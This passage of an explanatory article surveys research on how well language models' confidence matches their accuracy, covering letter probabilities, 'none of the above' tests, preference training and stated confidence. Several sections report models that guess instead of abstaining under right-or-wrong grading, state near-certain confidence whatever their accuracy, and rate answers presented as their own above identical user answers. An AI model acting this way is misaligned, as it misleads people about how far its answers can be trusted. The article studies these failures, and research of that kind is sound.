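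The letters' total probability of 0.30 is not an estimate of that 0.80. A prompt that clearly calls for a letter can push the total to 0.99 even if every option is wrong. A chatty model can give the letters very little probability on an easy question because its replies tend to start with "Sure" or "Certainly". Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had to leave the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B out of their test of letter probabilities because no letter was among the model's 20 most probable tokens. For the other models, they used software that allows only a letter as the answer, which forces the condition to be true.

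### Different wordings of one answer

Testers can also compare the probabilities of the options written out in full. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, and this can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

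Renormalising over the options doesn't help, since it leaves their ratios unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, its score is 200. If "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0001, its score is 40. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on questions about everyday life and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier science set. The score measures how much the question raises an option's probability, and is not itself a probability.

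*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which wordings missing from the list can't change the top option. The total probability outside the list must be smaller than the gap between the two leading options. In the table of letters, the outside probability is 0.70 and the gap is 0.165, so the condition fails. If replies that begin "The answer is C" held 0.20 of that 0.70 and replies meaning B held none of it, C would overtake B.

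Showing the model lettered options avoids most of this competition, because each option is then represented by a single token, its letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) considered it crucial that the model sees the options before choosing, and did not expect calibrated answers otherwise.

### Questions with no correct option

Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions by weighing the options against each other. To test whether it recognises a correct answer on its own merits, they replaced the last option with "none of the above", mainly using MMLU, a collection of questions from 57 subjects. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

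Those models are now old, but a similar change also lowered the accuracy of newer ones in 2025. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) varied questions so that a model could not get them right by recognising a familiar answer. Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU, and individual losses across the study's two datasets ranged from 10% to 93%. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate model tested, but DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most robust to the change.

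Kim and Jung removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. The table covers five of their nine models. For each model, the last column includes only questions it had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was present. These results concern the models' written answers, not their token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct option listed | Chose an option after its removal | Same, on questions it reliably got right |
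|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The prompt's scoring rule gave 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for an invalid one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 5p − 1, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 0.20. Someone who thought the nine remaining options equally likely should abstain. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 moved the threshold to 0.11 or 0.33 but hardly changed how often the models picked an invalid option. The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash reliably got right, it chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 9.1% when the prompt also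 mentioned that there might be no valid option.

One plausible cause is the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess never scores worse than abstaining. MMLU-Pro, the source of Kim and Jung's questions, is one of them.

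*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tests three "decision models", which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. These probabilities always sum to one. One task gives the facts of a case and asks which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were violated. In some cases, none of the ten articles was violated.

| Model | ECE, one article violated | Average confidence, none violated | Chose "none of the above" when offered, none violated |
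|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 3 points | 0.83 | 37% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 1 point | 0.87 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 1 point | 0.87 | 17% |

All three models were close to calibrated when exactly one choice was correct, but they were also highly confident when no choice was correct. Testing them only on cases with one violated article would have revealed almost no problems.

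The models did better when the wrong choices were easier to dismiss. They selected "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time on lists of unrelated choices, and 79% to 88% of the time on lists of passages that resembled the right one without supporting the answer.

The assumption also fails when several choices are correct. Munot gave the models five identical copies of a correct choice. Each copy is certainly correct, but the five probabilities can average only 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities averaged 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

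Munot also removed the top choice from lists with several correct ones. In one task, d1's probability for the next correct passage then averaged 0.70. It would have averaged 0.80 if the probabilities of the remaining choices had kept their ratios, as Luce's axiom requires. The list of choices is part of the model's input, so removing one can change the scores of all the others.

### Calibration before preference training

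Researchers use at least four different numbers as a language model's confidence in an answer.

| Number | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Letter probability | Read the softmax outputs for the letters and renormalise |
| P(True) | Show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the softmax output for "true" |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" |
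| Agreement | Sample many replies and count how many give the same answer |

Letter probability and P(True) are token probabilities. Stated confidence is text that the model writes. Agreement uses sampling to estimate the total probability of all replies that give a particular answer.

Letter probabilities have mostly been well calibrated in models that have only been pretrained. Kadavath and colleagues found this on MMLU and a large collection of other tasks, and calibration improved with model size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports good calibration for the pretrained GPT-4 on part of MMLU.

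Kalai and colleagues offer a short explanation. Let A be the set of replies to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model gives A a total probability of 0.50, but only 40% of the training text falls in A. Multiplying the probability of everything in A by a factor s, and then rescaling so that the total is one, changes the loss. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is

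0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

so a slightly smaller s gives a lower loss. The best s is 2/3, which brings the total for A down to 0.40. Training will usually find such a simple improvement, as Błasiok and colleagues argued for classifiers. This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns the total on one side of a single threshold.

Calibration of this kind doesn't stop a model from writing falsehoods. If the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the date that the model then writes is wrong 364 times in 365. Extending a result from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays

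error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − δ − small terms

where δ is the gap in total probability, 0.10 in the example above. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how many facts the training text leaves out. If it is 20%, δ is zero and there are 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18%.

A model can avoid the bound by replying "I don't know", but its output then no longer matches the text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider such errors inevitable only for pretrained models.

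### Calibration after preference training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations and then on preferences. Preference training raises the probability of replies that people, or a model trained to imitate their judgements, rate more highly. The softmax outputs then give the probability that the model will write each token, but they are no longer optimized to match the frequencies of tokens in any text.

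This can spoil calibration. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct letter and 0 otherwise, the model earns the most reward on average by always giving the most likely letter. Maximising this reward is the same as minimising one minus the output for the true class, the loss that would make the animal classifier falsely certain about the blurred shape.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's letter probabilities became much less calibrated after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six openly available models. They compared each pretrained model with its fine-tuned version on MMLU, using the same plain prompt for both, then repeated the test with the fine-tuned version's usual chat format. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities.

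| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Fine-tuning made every model more accurate and less calibrated, and it did most of the damage before the chat format came into play. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, so an error of about 42 points means it was almost certain of nearly every answer. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the error as covering all four options, but errors this large fit only the top one.)

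Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the model families they tested. Many fine-tuned models gave nearly all the probability to one letter on every question, although Mistral's models were an exception. This can happen even when ECE is low. A model that is right on 95% of questions and certain of every answer has an ECE of only 5%, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

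Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version spread it across the options and were sometimes better calibrated than the pretrained models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

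It is less clear how much of the damage can be reversed. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired a preference-trained model's calibration on three tests by applying a temperature of 2.5. Müller and colleagues reply that no correction can restore information the probabilities have lost. That is true if the model gives every answer the same confidence. But confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999, which look almost the same on a plot, differ by 4.6 in log-odds, so some of the information may survive in the logits.

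### Confidence stated in words

When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the softmax gives the probability of writing "90", which might be 0.6. Neither number necessarily matches how often the model is right. A model learns from pretraining which percentages people tend to write, and grading only its answers does not train it to give more accurate percentages. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration will remain poor until developers measure it alongside accuracy.

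In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% for almost all of its answers, and about 82% of those answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a wider range of stated confidence. It was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored stated confidence by squared error, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would normally get by always stating 50%. The paper treats these scores as measures of calibration, but squared error also depends on refinement, which is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Part of the larger models' advantage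 may therefore come from better refinement. On questions nobody could know the answer to, strong models were underconfident. They stated 25%, the value for "I don't know", but their guesses were right more often.

The percentages a model states for different options don't have to sum to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so a quarter of the proposed answers were correct. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B's stated percentages had a calibration error of 71 points, which suggests that it stated about 96% on average, whichever option it was judging. Its P(True) error was 65 points. In most of the other models, P(True) had errors between 11 and 32 points, far lower than those of stated percentages.

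Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Models were more confident in their "own" answers by 16 percentage points on average for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high". An answer is equally likely to be right whoever gives it, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

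### Calibration over meanings

Confidence can also be measured by how often sampled replies agree, which requires no lettered options and doesn't split probability between different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70, and the model is calibrated if the most common answer is right on 70% of questions with that confidence.

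In a set of more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Even the small ones were well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues build their explanation on the work of Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose that, on a certain set of questions, 70% of a model's replies to each question give the same answer, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of that answer less probable. Because it generates text one token at a time, it has to start this adjustment at the first token, which it can do only if it can already predict how its reply is likely to turn out. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment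 would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs that training finds these adjustments, and rely on experiments for the rest.

According to the explanation, step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance. Pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were miscalibrated toward underconfidence. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the replies gave it.

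Preference training can also break calibration, since it doesn't use cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, while one that had also gone through preference training was much worse. This comparison separates the effects of the two fine-tuning stages, which most tests of fine-tuned models can't do.

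Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fine-tuned and reasoning models. In 685,000 long replies from 12 of these models, they found that agreement was well calibrated but P(True) and stated confidence were not. They present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, but Nakkiran and colleagues found many fine-tuned models overconfident by the same kind of measure.

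Differences in method could explain the conflict. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models whether each option was correct, one at a time, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues let the models answer freely. Müller and colleagues also summarise calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has a perfect correlation but is overconfident by 20 percentage points throughout. Their results are good evidence that agreement separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, but weaker evidence that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

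Agreement among replies is also misleading when a model repeats the same mistake, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. Every question in both studies had a known correct answer. If someone asks for the year of an event that never happened and all 50 replies name the same year, agreement is 100% but the answer is false.
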